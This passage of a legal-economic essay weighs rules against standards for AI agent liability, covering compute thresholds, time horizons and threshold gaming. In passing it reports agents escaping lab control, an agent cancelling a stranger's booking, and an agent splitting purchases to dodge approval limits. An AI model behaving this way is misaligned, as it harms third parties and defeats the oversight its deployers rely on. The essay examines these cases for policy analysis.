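The rule requiring confirmation for irreversible actions has the same faults. Nobody can unsend an email, so an agent that sends a dentist's appointment reminders would need confirmation for each one. But an agent could do a lot of damage by overcharging a thousand tenants without needing any confirmation, because the landlord could reverse the charges the next day.

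When Diver adds exceptions to the pilot rule, each one brings back one of the original problems. Exempting the "reasonably healthy" is vague. Exempting anyone who can lift 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes is clear, but has little to do with flying. Exempting pilots according to a set of medical tables is accurate but laborious. Exceptions for emails would have the same problems. An exception for "routine" messages would be vague, one for messages under 100 words would be clear but irrelevant, and a full list of permitted messages would be long. People would also keep applying for new exceptions, and handling their applications would use up part of the rule's savings.

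Standards produce errors too, because judges and the people they judge can misread a vague test. In Diver's terms, a lawmaker who moves from a standard to a rule may exchange errors of misapplication for errors of misspecification. The error term in the break-even sum is therefore the difference between these two kinds of error. If judges and juries would often get "reasonable care" wrong for agents, which is plausible while nobody agrees on what careful deployment looks like, a mediocre rule could still be the better choice.

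Diver also describes a way to measure all this. A researcher gives a sample of the people bound by a law some hypothetical cases and asks them to apply it. The share who agree with one another measures how clear the wording is, the share who agree with the drafters measures how well it fits its purpose, and the time they take measures how hard it is to use. Diver thought of these as expensive substitutes for the real values, but a legislature could test a few hundred deployers, giving half the confirmation rule and half "reasonable care", for much less than the $10 million in the example.

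### Warning, equal treatment and discretion

Lawyers argued about rules and standards long before economists did, mostly in terms of fairness. *Form and Substance in Private Law Adjudication* (Kennedy 1976) is one classic treatment. The traditional case for rules is that they restrain officials, who cannot favour their friends if the outcome depends on an easily checked fact, and that they let people know in advance where they stand. But rules can be arbitrary in particular cases. A law that lets people make binding contracts at 21 excludes some mature 20-year-olds and includes some immature 22-year-olds.

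Kennedy also connected the form of law with its moral content. In his view, people who prefer rules tend to be individualists, who think everyone may pursue their own interests within known limits, while people who prefer standards tend to think we owe others some consideration even where no rule demands it. In the gym case, an individualist could say that the gym left its system open and that no rule forbade using it. Someone who prefers standards could say that Andrew should have thought about the person at the front of the queue.

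*The Justices of Rules and Standards* (Sullivan, 1992), a study of the US Supreme Court, showed that supporters of rules and supporters of standards can claim the same values. Both can claim fairness, since a rule gives the same result to everyone who meets the same conditions, and a standard lets a court notice differences that a rule ignores. Both can also claim to be democratic, since elected lawmakers make the choices under rules, and judges applying standards have to weigh the competing interests openly and explain the result. General appeals to fairness therefore will not settle the choice between rules and standards, for AI agents or for anything else.

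Fairness to particular people may still be a reason to prefer a rule. OpenAI has lawyers and a record of its own incidents, so it needs little warning that its agents sometimes escape. A hobbyist with an open-source program has neither, so the argument for clear notice is much stronger for the hobbyist. The argument that rules limit discretion is weaker than it looks for both. A rule takes discretion from the judge, but legislators still choose who loses when they draw the line, and officials choose whom to pursue where an agency enforces the rule.

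Diver proposes converting all these values into social costs and benefits, because they conflict and a drafter needs a common measure. Someone who believes that people are owed fair warning no matter what will reject that step and want a rule even where the break-even calculation favors a standard.

### Enforcing the rule before anyone is hurt

The discussion so far has assumed that a court applies the rule in a lawsuit, after the harm. An inspector could also enforce it beforehand, by checking deployers' logs and fining those whose logs lack confirmations. The economist Steven Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, names four considerations for deciding when society should rely on this kind of regulation and when it should let victims sue.

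The choice between liability and regulation depends first on who knows more about the risks and benefits of an activity. If companies know more than officials, the threat of liability is the better tool, because it lets them choose their precautions. Developers know far more about their models than any agency does, but their knowledge of what each deployer will connect the model to is more limited. Buiten, de Streel and Peitz (2022) argue in *The Law and Economics of AI Liability* that autonomy shifts control from users to producers, which is a reason to place more of the liability on developers. An agency's one advantage is that it could collect incidents from every company, while each company sees mainly its own.

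Even a clear rule will not make a start-up pay damages it cannot afford. An inspector who can shut the start-up down before it does harm solves part of that problem, and so does a requirement to carry insurance. Buiten and colleagues note that lawmakers sometimes attach such a requirement to strict liability.

Companies can also avoid being sued because victims don't know who hurt them, or because each victim lost too little to hire a lawyer. Both problems are likely with agents, as in the gym case, and they favour regulation. Diver makes the related point that harmful conduct that is easy to conceal calls for especially clear rules. A duty to keep records and to notify people whose accounts an agent has changed would be easy to state clearly and would make more lawsuits possible.

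Shavell's last consideration, administrative cost, favours liability. Courts spend money only when somebody has been hurt and sues. An agency that inspected 2,000 deployers would spend most of its budget on firms whose agents never harmed anyone.

Shavell concluded that neither liability nor regulation is good enough alone and that society should usually combine them. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, worked out how to do this when companies are unsure what a court will count as negligent. That uncertainty can lead some companies to take too little care, which a regulatory minimum can correct. The minimum should be lower than the ideal level of care, because the threat of a lawsuit will push companies some way above the minimum. If regulators set it at the ideal level and lawsuits continued, companies would tend to spend too much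 on care.

This gives an economic reason for the American doctrine that obeying a safety statute does not fully protect a defendant. European law similarly combines regulation with liability. EU safety legislation requires producers to identify hazards, warn consumers and withdraw dangerous products, and producers also owe damages for defects. A law that makes compliance a complete defence removes that liability, so its drafters would have to set the conditions for compliance much closer to the ideal.

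### Are agents' actions alike?

The enormous number of actions agents take does not by itself make rules cheaper. The break-even calculation depends on how many people ask a legal question. A deployer asks what safeguards to install once, when setting up the agent, and perhaps again after a major update, so a million bookings may involve one such decision.

Similarity is harder to judge. Agents are more alike than drivers in one respect, because many of them run on the same few models. Everybody who connected OpenClaw to Claude in August 2026 was using much the same combination as Andrew, with some of the same weaknesses. One study of that combination would have helped them all, whereas studying one bad driver teaches us little about the next.

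The harm, however, depends on what the agent is connected to. In *EU liability rules for the age of artificial intelligence*, Buiten, de Streel and Peitz (2021) warn that a list of "high-risk" AI systems may presuppose that a system is equally risky in every use. They also doubt that lawmakers can draw a clear general line between ordinary and autonomous systems. They would add strict liability for AI operators only in particular sectors or uses. A rule for every AI agent would have both problems. For example, it would treat a restaurant-booking assistant like an agent that moves money between companies.

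Buiten and colleagues also suggest that courts may need to judge autonomous systems by their overall failure rate rather than by a single error. A legislature could turn that into a rule, for example by allowing at most one unauthorised action in 100,000 tasks. This rate would be meaningful only across a large group of similar tasks, and an agent's record with restaurant bookings is weak evidence of how it will handle bank transfers.

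We are more likely to find similar conduct by looking at what agents do to other people's property and accounts. Agents often affect the outside world through familiar steps like paying, logging in, sending and deleting. A payment is much the same act whether it buys flowers or a concert ticket. A short rule would have covered the gym case: "No agent may change another person's booking without that person's permission." It needs few exceptions and applies to thousands of deployers, so the conditions that favour rules seem to hold here.

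They hold much less well for the question in *California v. OpenAI*. Only a handful of companies test the most advanced models, and each builds its own test environment. Diver observed that lawmakers tend to write vaguer tests for licences than for prohibitions, because a licence usually concerns a large, complicated decision that comes up rarely. Deciding how to test or release a frontier model is that kind of decision. Drafting would also be expensive, because the companies hold most of the information. Investigators of the Hugging Face break-in could read transcripts of what the agents did, but lawmakers writing a rule beforehand would have had to imagine hundreds of agents finding one another, along with many other possibilities that have never occurred.

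Even the short rules about payments and accounts would leave gaps, because an agent may reach its goal by a step that nobody thought to list. A standard would have to cover those gaps.

### Would machines end the choice?

Casey and Niblett (2017), in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, predicted that technology would make this comparison obsolete. Legislators would state a goal, such as keeping road deaths below a certain number. Machines would predict which conduct served the goal and send each person a simple command for their situation, which Casey and Niblett call a micro-directive. A driver might see a personal speed limit that changed with the weather, the hour and the driver's record. The driver would know the limit in advance, as with a rule, and the limit would fit the circumstances as closely as a judge's ruling under a standard.

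The scheme might suit agents better than drivers, because having to ask permission before each step would annoy a driver but not a program. Andrew's agent could have asked before cancelling the stranger's place and been refused within a second. Once somebody had built the system, each additional command would cost almost nothing, so rare or varied conduct would no longer be a reason to prefer standards.

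Casey and Niblett have since acknowledged, however, that lawmakers would have to state the law's objective for such a system more precisely than anyone has required of them before. Lawmakers often choose vague words because they cannot agree on clearer ones, and Diver expects this most in large bodies whose members have different values. For agents, legislators would have to decide how much inconvenience to users is justified to prevent one wrongly cancelled booking. The system would also need data. Police and insurers have records of millions of car crashes, but a machine would have had few records of agents attacking companies from which to predict the events of July 2026.

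Other critics would object to the idea even if it worked. Endicott and Yeung (2021), in *The death of law*, defend general, public laws against computer-generated personal ones on rule-of-law grounds. Mireille Hildebrandt thinks computational law has no future in constitutional democracies, because it turns law into a tool of whoever enacts or runs it. With AI agents, it matters who runs the system. If a government server approved an action that then hurt someone, the deployer would have a strong argument that it did nothing wrong, and the victim might be left to sue the government. If the developers ran the server, they would be writing the law that governs their own products.

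Computers could also make standards more attractive. Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* argues that better legal search and prediction will reduce the uncertainty that is the main drawback of standards, without making them less adaptable to new facts. In the break-even example, suppose AI tools cut the price of good legal advice, so that a rule saves each deployer $1,000 a year instead of $4,000. The total yearly savings drop from $11 million to $5 million, and the rule has to last two years to pay for itself. But if the same tools also cut the drafting cost from $10 million to $2.5 million, six months is enough. AI could therefore favour either rules or standards, depending on whether the cost of drafting or of advice falls faster. For now, prediction tools can help a driver's lawyer more than a deployer's, because few cases about agents have been decided.

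## How quickly do rules and precedents go out of date as agents improve?

The detailed rule in the break-even example repays its drafting cost in eleven months. A rule like that would be well worth drafting for airline pilots, whose age limit stood for nearly fifty years. It might not be worth drafting for AI agents, because the facts that lawmakers study while drafting can change before the rule takes effect. Court decisions can have the same problem. By the time a judge explains what a careful deployer should have done with a particular agent, people may have stopped using it.

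### How fast agents are improving

METR, the evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, publishes the best-known measure of agents' progress. Its "time horizon" is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR times people with relevant skills on a set of tasks and gives the same tasks to each model. It then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The curve has this form:

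chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. A 27-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person 27 hours, which models usually finish much faster.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025. Those two figures imply a doubling about every 4.2 months, but METR measured them on different sets of tasks. Both rates are faster than the doubling about every seven months that METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports for 2019 to 2025.

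### What the time horizon leaves out

For anyone writing liability law, the main gap in the horizon is that it measures how long a task a model can finish but not the harm the model does to other people's property along the way. Andrew's agent would have passed a test that checked only whether he had moved up the waitlist.

A 50% success rate is also far below what most deployers need. If β were 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about seven hours, and 98% of the time only on tasks of about half an hour. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) points out that some work is worth automating only at 98% reliability or better. METR also reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, where a model operates software by looking at the screen. If that ratio still held, a 27-hour horizon would shrink to between 16 and 40 minutes for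 an agent that books classes by looking at a web page.

Progress has been fastest where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds the acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, which developers have targeted in training. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's November update added tasks that call for judgment, such as designing a new test for AI models, and its staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's data with those OpenAI and Google measured on their own employees' work. Naam found that the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times longer at an 80% success rate, and that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October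 2026 than the extrapolations predicted.

METR's time horizon estimate for any one model is rough. In January 2026, METR estimated 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The growth rate is more robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, though a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

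Some doublings of AI time horizons are harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Beyond half an hour, difficulty for AI rises fairly regularly with the time a task takes humans, so the unevenness affects the early history more than the current trend.

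### How long the law takes

Federal agencies write most of the detailed safety rules in the United States. An economically significant rule takes about 2.5 years from its first appearance on an agency's agenda, and almost four at the Environmental Protection Agency, according to a count by the consumer group Public Citizen cited in Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016). When an agency first published an early notice asking for comments, the average was 4.4 years, according to Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights*. In 2009 GAO, Congress's auditor, found that 16 rules took an average of about four years, ranging from one year to nearly 14.

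The libertarian Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification?* reports a median rulemaking time of 13 months and attributes delays to particular agencies rather than the whole system. The workplace-safety regulator, for example, issued four rules in the period studied, each taking a decade on average. Rules about AI agents could meet the same kind of industry resistance as workplace-safety rules. These figures exclude the time Congress takes to give an agency its powers.

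Courts are no quicker when a case goes to trial. In the year to 30 June 2026, the median federal civil case that reached trial took 33.7 months to get there, according to U.S. Courts. The median civil case overall ended after 6.9 months, since parties settle and judges dismiss weak claims. But settlements set no precedents, and trials are rare. Federal judges completed 15 trials, including criminal ones, for every 581 cases they closed.

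### Working out the lag

If the current trend held, these delays would translate into growth as follows:

doublings = delay in months ÷ 3.6

growth in time horizon = 2^doublings

Two years allows about 6.7 doublings, or roughly a hundredfold increase, and three years allows 10 doublings, or roughly a thousandfold increase. The last column of the table uses the older rate of one doubling every seven months, for readers who find Naam's criticism persuasive.

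| Delay | Months | Growth at the current rate | Growth at the older rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal rule, Cato's median | 13 | 12-fold | 4-fold |
| Two years | 24 | 100-fold | 11-fold |
| Economically significant rule, Public Citizen's count | 30 | 320-fold | 20-fold |
| Federal civil case that reaches trial, median | 33.7 | 660-fold | 28-fold |
| Three years | 36 | 1,000-fold | 35-fold |
| GAO's average for 16 rules | 48 | 10,000-fold | 120-fold |

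The lower rows are arithmetic, not forecasts. A thousandfold rise from 27 hours would give a horizon of more than 13 years of full-time work. METR doubts that such a horizon would have a clear meaning, because every task in its set is self-contained, while long human projects involve colleagues and managers.

The effect of a hundredfold rise in what agents can do depends on whether a rule's content relied on their abilities when lawmakers wrote it. The short rule against changing another person's booking without permission did not, so it would work as well for a far more capable agent as for Andrew's. A rule requiring a person to read the full log of an agent's work before the work takes effect would be sensible while the log holds what a person could do in an hour. After five doublings, or 18 months, the log would hold most of a working week, and reviewers would start approving logs without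 reading them. The rule would have failed by then, and another five doublings would make little difference to it, so the law does not get worse in proportion to the rise in agents' abilities.

### A tugboat without a radio

A rule reflects what its drafters knew, even when a court applies it to later cases. A court applying a standard can instead consider what people knew when the defendant acted, and *The T.J. Hooper* shows how much that can matter.

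In March 1928 two tugs, the *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*, were towing barges of coal from Virginia to New York. The government was broadcasting storm warnings by radio twice a day. Other tugs nearby heard them and took shelter in Delaware Bay. The *Hooper* and the *Montrose* had only their masters' own receivers, which were broken. Both tugs kept going, and two barges sank in the gale.

Congress had required certain ships carrying many people to have a radio transmitter so that they could call for help. Judge Learned Hand found this rule irrelevant because the tugs needed a receiver, to get weather reports. Lawmakers had settled the rule's content before cheap receivers and regular broadcasts existed. The standard of reasonable care did not specify equipment in advance, so Hand could hold the owners liable once receivers were cheap and useful.

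The same reasoning could apply to agents. If a cheap program that blocks unauthorised changes to strangers' accounts came out next month, a court could expect deployers to use it soon afterwards, even if no agency had yet required it.

Hand decided *The T.J. Hooper* in 1932, four years after the storm. The delay did little harm, because ships still needed weather reports and radio receivers still provided them. At the current rate of progress, agents would go through 13 doublings in four years. If *California v. OpenAI* took as long as the median federal case, a court would hear it around September 2029, though this is only a rough guide because the case is in a state court. The court would then decide what a careful laboratory should have done in July 2026. Its decision could be entirely fair to OpenAI but tell other laboratories little about the models they were testing by then.

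The more general a rule or precedent is, the longer it lasts, but the less specific guidance it gives. A ruling that OpenAI should have closed a particular network route would be out of date almost at once. A more general ruling, that laboratories must expect their agents to look for ways out, would last much longer but leave engineers with nearly as much to work out as "reasonable care" does.

### Judging 2026 from 2029

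In principle, the court should consider only what people could have known at the time. Hindsight bias, the tendency to see past events as more predictable than they were, makes this difficult. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated the bias in experiments in the 1970s.

In 1995, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested how hindsight affects judgments of negligence. They asked one group, in a mock city hearing, to decide whether the risk of a flood justified paying for a precaution at a drawbridge. They told a second group that the city had skipped the precaution and a flood had followed, and asked whether the city was negligent. Both groups saw the same evidence of risk. In the first group, 24% thought the precaution necessary, while 57% of the second group found the city negligent. A third group did no better after a warning about hindsight.

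Fast progress probably makes hindsight bias worse. Jurors in 2029 will know what happened at Hugging Face and will have spent three years with much stronger agents, so they will find it hard to remember how surprising it was in July 2026 that hundreds of agents could find one another. The gym case raises the same problem on a small scale. The Australian Signals Directorate didn't recommend that people approve agents' actions until it had read about Andrew, but a judge who has read that advice may find it obvious that Andrew should have followed it.

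If a laboratory records before a test which escapes it considered and why it thought its safeguards were sufficient, a court can examine that reasoning instead of guessing at it. Such records can also hurt the defendant. OpenAI's log of more than 80 losses of control would show a court that the company knew about the general danger, however obvious that danger seems to jurors now.

Even a judge free of hindsight bias may announce a duty that nobody had stated before. Legislatures usually make rules for future conduct, but courts normally apply a new ruling to the parties in front of them. In 1932, a court decided that the tug owners should have had radios in 1928. This looks unfair, and it may be unfair to a hobbyist like Andrew.

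The person he harmed had no warning either, and somebody has to bear the loss. Making the deployer pay seems less unfair than leaving the loss with a stranger who did not know the agent existed, since the deployer could have asked what it was able to do. The argument is weaker for punishment, which goes beyond covering the victim's loss. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the US Supreme Court struck down a huge award of punitive damages partly because the company had no fair notice that its conduct could bring such a severe penalty. A new duty is therefore easier to justify in a claim for compensation than in one for penalties.

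### A rule that technique overtook: compute thresholds

The clearest example of an ageing AI rule is the threshold based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". The developer must then test it for serious risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

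The choice was reasonable because lawmakers wanted to identify the most powerful models before anyone had used them, and larger training runs had reliably produced more capable models. A developer knows roughly how much computing it will use before training starts. The high cost of large training runs also kept hobbyists and most universities outside the law's scope. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who defended compute thresholds in 2024, recommended them as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, but did not consider compute a measure of danger.

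Developers soon found ways to get more capability from the same training compute. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. Such a model does better when it uses more computing on each question, which a count of training compute leaves out. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which matched o1 on several mathematics and coding tests. Outside estimates put the training compute of its base model at roughly 3 × 10^24 operations, under a third of the EU's threshold.

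Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a stronger model's answers, weakened the thresholds further. In early 2025, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere trained an existing open model on 1,000 worked answers from a Google model. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips, and the resulting model, s1, beat an early version of o1 on competition mathematics. In that time, the chips could have performed at most about 2.5 × 10^19 operations, or 1/400,000 of the EU's threshold.

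The thresholds also became too broad. GPT-4 was probably the first model to pass 10^25 operations, in 2023, and by mid-2025 more than 30 had done so, including some that were no longer close to the frontier.

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The European Commission kept its threshold but issued guidelines in July 2025 that count the computing used for later training and for generating training data. Under the same guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original compute. The s1 project used far less. California's 2025 law on frontier models also counts later training towards its threshold of 10^26. A bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further and covered models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million. None of these rules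 counts the computing a model uses while answering.

The AI Act has held up better than its compute threshold because its drafters allowed exceptions. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk after considering its test results, number of users and other factors. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model poses no such risk. The threshold therefore determines who must argue for a different classification, which limits the damage when the threshold is wrong. If lawmakers had made strict liability depend on the same threshold without exceptions, victims of a distilled model below it would have had to prove negligence, while victims of an equally capable but larger model above it would not.

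### Keeping a rule current

An expiry date forces lawmakers to revisit a rule. Utah's 2024 AI act was due to expire in May 2025. That spring the legislature extended it to July 2027 and narrowed its requirements on telling customers that they are talking to an AI. But legislators can also renew a law without much thought, as Congress has often done with surveillance powers. Expiry is less risky for liability than for licensing, because ordinary negligence law still applies when a liability rule lapses. The date should fall after the rule has repaid its drafting cost, so six months would have been too short in the break-even example.

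Lawmakers can also let someone else update the details. The AI Act allows the Commission to change the compute threshold by itself. The European Parliament and the member states then have three months to object, which they can extend to six. Six months is less than two doublings and far shorter than GAO's four-year average. Texas's law has a similar effect because it refers to the latest version of the NIST framework. US federal agencies can't do this, since their rules may adopt only a specific edition of an outside document, and adopting the next one takes another rulemaking. California's law only tells a state department to recommend new definitions each year, so the legislature must still enact any change.

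Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, want software to apply changes in the law. They object that courts answer questions about agents' liability slowly and after the fact. In their design, deployers register each agent under a person or company that is accountable for it, and software checks the agent's actions against machine-readable terms that reflect current law. This would deliver a new rule to every registered agent within seconds. Somebody would still have to decide on the new rule, and that decision causes most of the delay.

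A duty can also begin when a model passes a test. A law could, for example, require strict isolation for any model that completes half of a set of hacking exercises. Lawmakers would not have to predict when models will reach that level, and the duty would apply to a distilled model as well as a large one. But tests go out of date too. METR has had to keep adding harder tasks as models mastered the old ones, and it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its January set. Developers could also manipulate the results. And if the trigger had been an eight-hour time horizon, it would have been unclear whether Claude Opus 4.5 met it, because the model's plausible range ran from under two hours to over twenty.

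Fast growth makes such errors less serious than they look. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a measurement off by a factor of 2.3 makes the duty start about four months too early or too late. Almost any agency would take longer than that to rewrite the rule, and lawmakers who worry about starting late can set the trigger lower.

Capability tests suit developers better than deployers, since the harm an agent can do also depends on what its deployer connects it to. For deployers, the trigger could be a permission, such as permission to spend money or delete other people's records without approval. Andrew could have checked that in his agent's settings without knowing its time horizon.

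## Do bright-line conditions invite gaming?

When a rule depends on a permission in an agent's settings, a deployer can look up the permission but can also change it to escape the rule. Suppose a law required insurance for every agent that can spend more than $500 without asking. Some deployers would set the limit at $499, and others would run three agents with limits of $400 each. A less scrupulous deployer might lower the limit only during inspections. Another might ask users at sign-up to approve every purchase the agent could ever make, so that the agent would formally have asked before each one.

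People have gamed bright lines in all of these ways in tax, labour, pollution and accounting law, and researchers have measured some of the results. The temptation to game a condition depends on what the law gives those who meet it. A deployer gains little in an American negligence suit by gaming a safety statute, but it gains much more by gaming a condition that brings an exemption or a cap on damages. The Texas data-breach law, for example, offers its protection from exemplary damages only to businesses with fewer than 250 employees.

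### Staying just below the line

Economists use the word "notch" for a point where a tiny change in conduct brings a large change in tax or duty. The American gas-guzzler tax has several. A manufacturer owes $1,000 on each car with an official rating just under 22.5 miles per gallon and nothing on a car that reaches 22.5, and the tax rises in further steps as the rating falls. On a model that sells 20,000 cars, raising the rating from 22.4 to 22.5 saves the manufacturer $20 million. In *Car Notches*, Sallee and Slemrod (2012) found that ratings cluster on the favourable side of such steps. Without the tax, a rating of 22.4 should be about as common as 22.5. The extra tenth saves somebody who drives 15,000 miles a year only about three gallons of fuel annually.

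Under French labour law, a company that reaches 50 employees has to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, share profits with its staff, and accept higher liability for workplace accidents. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) studied the tax returns of French firms from 1995 to 2007 and based their main estimates on manufacturers. About 12% of firms with 49 workers had the same number a year later, compared with 4% of firms with 47 and 2% of firms with 52.

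To estimate what the line costs, they used the fact that the number of firms usually falls smoothly with size, in proportion to n^−β for firms with n workers. In France the curve bulges at 49, dips after 50 and then carries on at a lower level than before. A one-off cost of crossing the line would produce the bulge and the dip, but the lasting drop implies that every worker costs more from then on. Their formula is:

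τ = T^(−(1 − θ) ÷ (β − 1))

T is the number of firms above the line divided by the number predicted from the curve below it. θ measures how well a firm's output keeps up as it adds workers, and τ is the factor by which the law raises labour costs. With β at about 1.8 and θ at 0.8, the estimate of τ is 1.023, which is like a 2.3% tax on wages. This implies a T of about 0.91, so roughly 9% of the expected larger firms are missing. The estimated loss to the French economy is 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely.

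Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, checked the same threshold against payroll records, where a false entry brings heavy fines, and the spike at 49 disappeared. Companies had left the extra workers off their tax returns, where a wrong headcount carries no tax penalty. The share of firms declaring too few workers jumps from about 50% to 70% at the threshold. Firms with 50 workers tend to leave out one and firms with 51 tend to leave out two, which is hard to explain by careless counting.

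Garicano and colleagues considered misreporting and doubted that it mattered much, because it is punishable by fines and prison in France and because hours and investment per worker also rise just below the line. But if a firm with 51 workers declares only 49, dividing its true hours by the declared headcount makes each worker appear to work 4% longer. The payroll evidence is more convincing, so the line probably cost the economy much less than 3.4% of GDP. It also protected fewer workers than the law entitled to protection. Askenazy and colleagues found that the share of companies with a works council jumps from about 25% to 60% when the declared headcount passes 49. Unions and employees go by the declared number because it is often the only one they can see.

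A threshold for AI agents would often use numbers that companies report about themselves, as compute thresholds already do. The French experience suggests checking those numbers against records that somebody else keeps, such as a payment company's records of how much a deployer's agents spend.

### Splitting and pooling

Japan introduced a value-added tax of 3% in April 1989. A firm normally paid the tax it had collected on sales, minus the tax it had paid on purchases. Firms with annual sales of up to 500 million yen, about $3.3 million, could use a simpler method that assumed purchases were 80% of sales. Any firm whose purchases were really lower came out ahead:

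yearly gain = 3% × sales × (true value added as a share of sales − 20%)

A manufacturer with sales of 500 million yen and value added of 35% gained about 2.3 million yen, or $15,000. A manufacturer with sales of a billion yen gained nothing unless it split into two companies, which together gained $30,000.

Onji (2006), in *The response of firms to eligibility thresholds*, studied Japanese corporate groups using data on about 14,800 companies a year. After the tax reform, there were more companies just below the eligibility threshold than before, and the tax influenced the founding of 11% to 13% of the new companies that groups created between July 1988 and March 1991. Gains of $10,000 to $25,000 a year were enough to prompt a response, and most of the response came within 18 months. A newspaper reported that one producer of television advertisements had split into four. The tax code had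 provisions against splitting, but they depended on how the new company raised its capital, who owned its shares and what it did, and Onji judged that firms could easily arrange all of these to avoid the provisions.

Splitting to stay under a threshold is easier with software than with companies, since a deployer can copy an agent in seconds. The agent can also split its own work. If purchases above $500 need approval, an agent with a $600 task may place two $300 orders, even if nobody asked it to avoid the approval.

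Deployers can also game a rule by pooling risky tasks with trivial ones. If a rule allowed one unauthorised action in 100,000 tasks, a deployer with a dangerous agent could add a few hundred thousand tasks such as checking the weather to bring the rate within the limit. Owners also divide businesses to keep money from victims, but that is a question for the law of limited liability.

### Doing well only on the test

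Official tests of carbon dioxide emissions from European cars took place in a laboratory, under conditions that manufacturers knew exactly. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, compared the official ratings with drivers' records and found that cars emitted about 9% more on the road than their rating in 2001 and about 42% more in 2015. Between those years, European law began to penalise manufacturers with high average ratings. Manufacturers lowered their test results mostly by legal or nearly legal methods, such as using special tyres and a fully charged battery.

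Reynaert and Sallee (2021), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, also documented "startling increases in gaming". Their model shows why gaming by a few manufacturers can lead others to game. A policy that penalises high ratings roughly triples what a firm gains by gaming while all its rivals stay honest. An honest manufacturer then has to pay the full cost of cutting emissions while competing with firms that only cut their ratings.

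About 11 million Volkswagen diesel cars contained software that recognised the pattern of an official test and switched the pollution controls fully on. On the road the controls did much less, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University noticed the discrepancy when they drove the cars with portable measuring equipment, and in 2015 Volkswagen admitted using the software.

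A safety test for AI agents would face both problems. A developer can train an agent on tasks that resemble the test, much as a car maker can tune a car for a known driving cycle. If passing the test protects developers from paying damages, they all have a reason to do this, and each year a court will learn less from a good score about how the agent behaves in other people's accounts.

### Keeping to the words

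McBarnet and Whelan (1991), in *The Elusive Spirit of the Law*, studied how lawyers and accountants defeat a rule's purpose without breaking it, a practice the paper calls creative compliance. In Britain in the 1980s, a parent company had to include its subsidiaries' debts in its own accounts, and the law defined a subsidiary mainly as a company in which the parent held more than half the shares or controlled appointments to the board. Advisers designed companies that the parent ran in practice but that fell outside this definition, which kept their debts off the parent's accounts without any false statement. In 1989 Parliament widened the definition to cover companies over which the parent actually exercised a dominant influence.

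A creative complier can show a court everything it did, whereas Volkswagen had to hide its software because it was illegal. For example, a deployer that collects blanket approvals at sign-up can produce a complete and truthful log. If the law protects any deployer with such a log, a judge who thinks the approvals are worthless must still protect the deployer or read into the rule a requirement that its drafters left out.

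### Precise and general standards in accounting

Accounting offers the closest comparison because it has tried both a rule and a standard on the same question. A company that leases an aircraft for most of its useful life is in much the same position as one that borrows money to buy it. From 1976, American rules required the company to report the lease as a debt if it met any of several tests, including whether the lease lasted at least 75% of the aircraft's life or the payments were worth at least 90% of its price. The international standard required this if the lease transferred substantially all the risks and rewards of ownership.

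Under the American rules, a lease for 74% of an aircraft's life could stay off the balance sheet. Imhoff and Thomas found that companies responded by shifting systematically towards leases that they did not have to show as debt. By 1988, when they wrote, the standard-setting board had issued thirteen further pronouncements on leases. In 2005 the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission estimated that American companies owed about $1.25 trillion under leases that did not appear as debts.

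*Standard Precision and Aggressive Financial Reporting*, a paper on the website of the international accounting body, concludes that the evidence does not support those who expected precise standards to reduce manipulation by leaving managers less room for judgment. Its main example is *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards* (Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis, 2011), which reports two experiments with chief financial officers. The officers who received the less precise standard reported less aggressively and, more surprisingly, agreed more with one another. A strong audit committee, the part of a board that oversees the accounts, made officers with the precise standard less aggressive.

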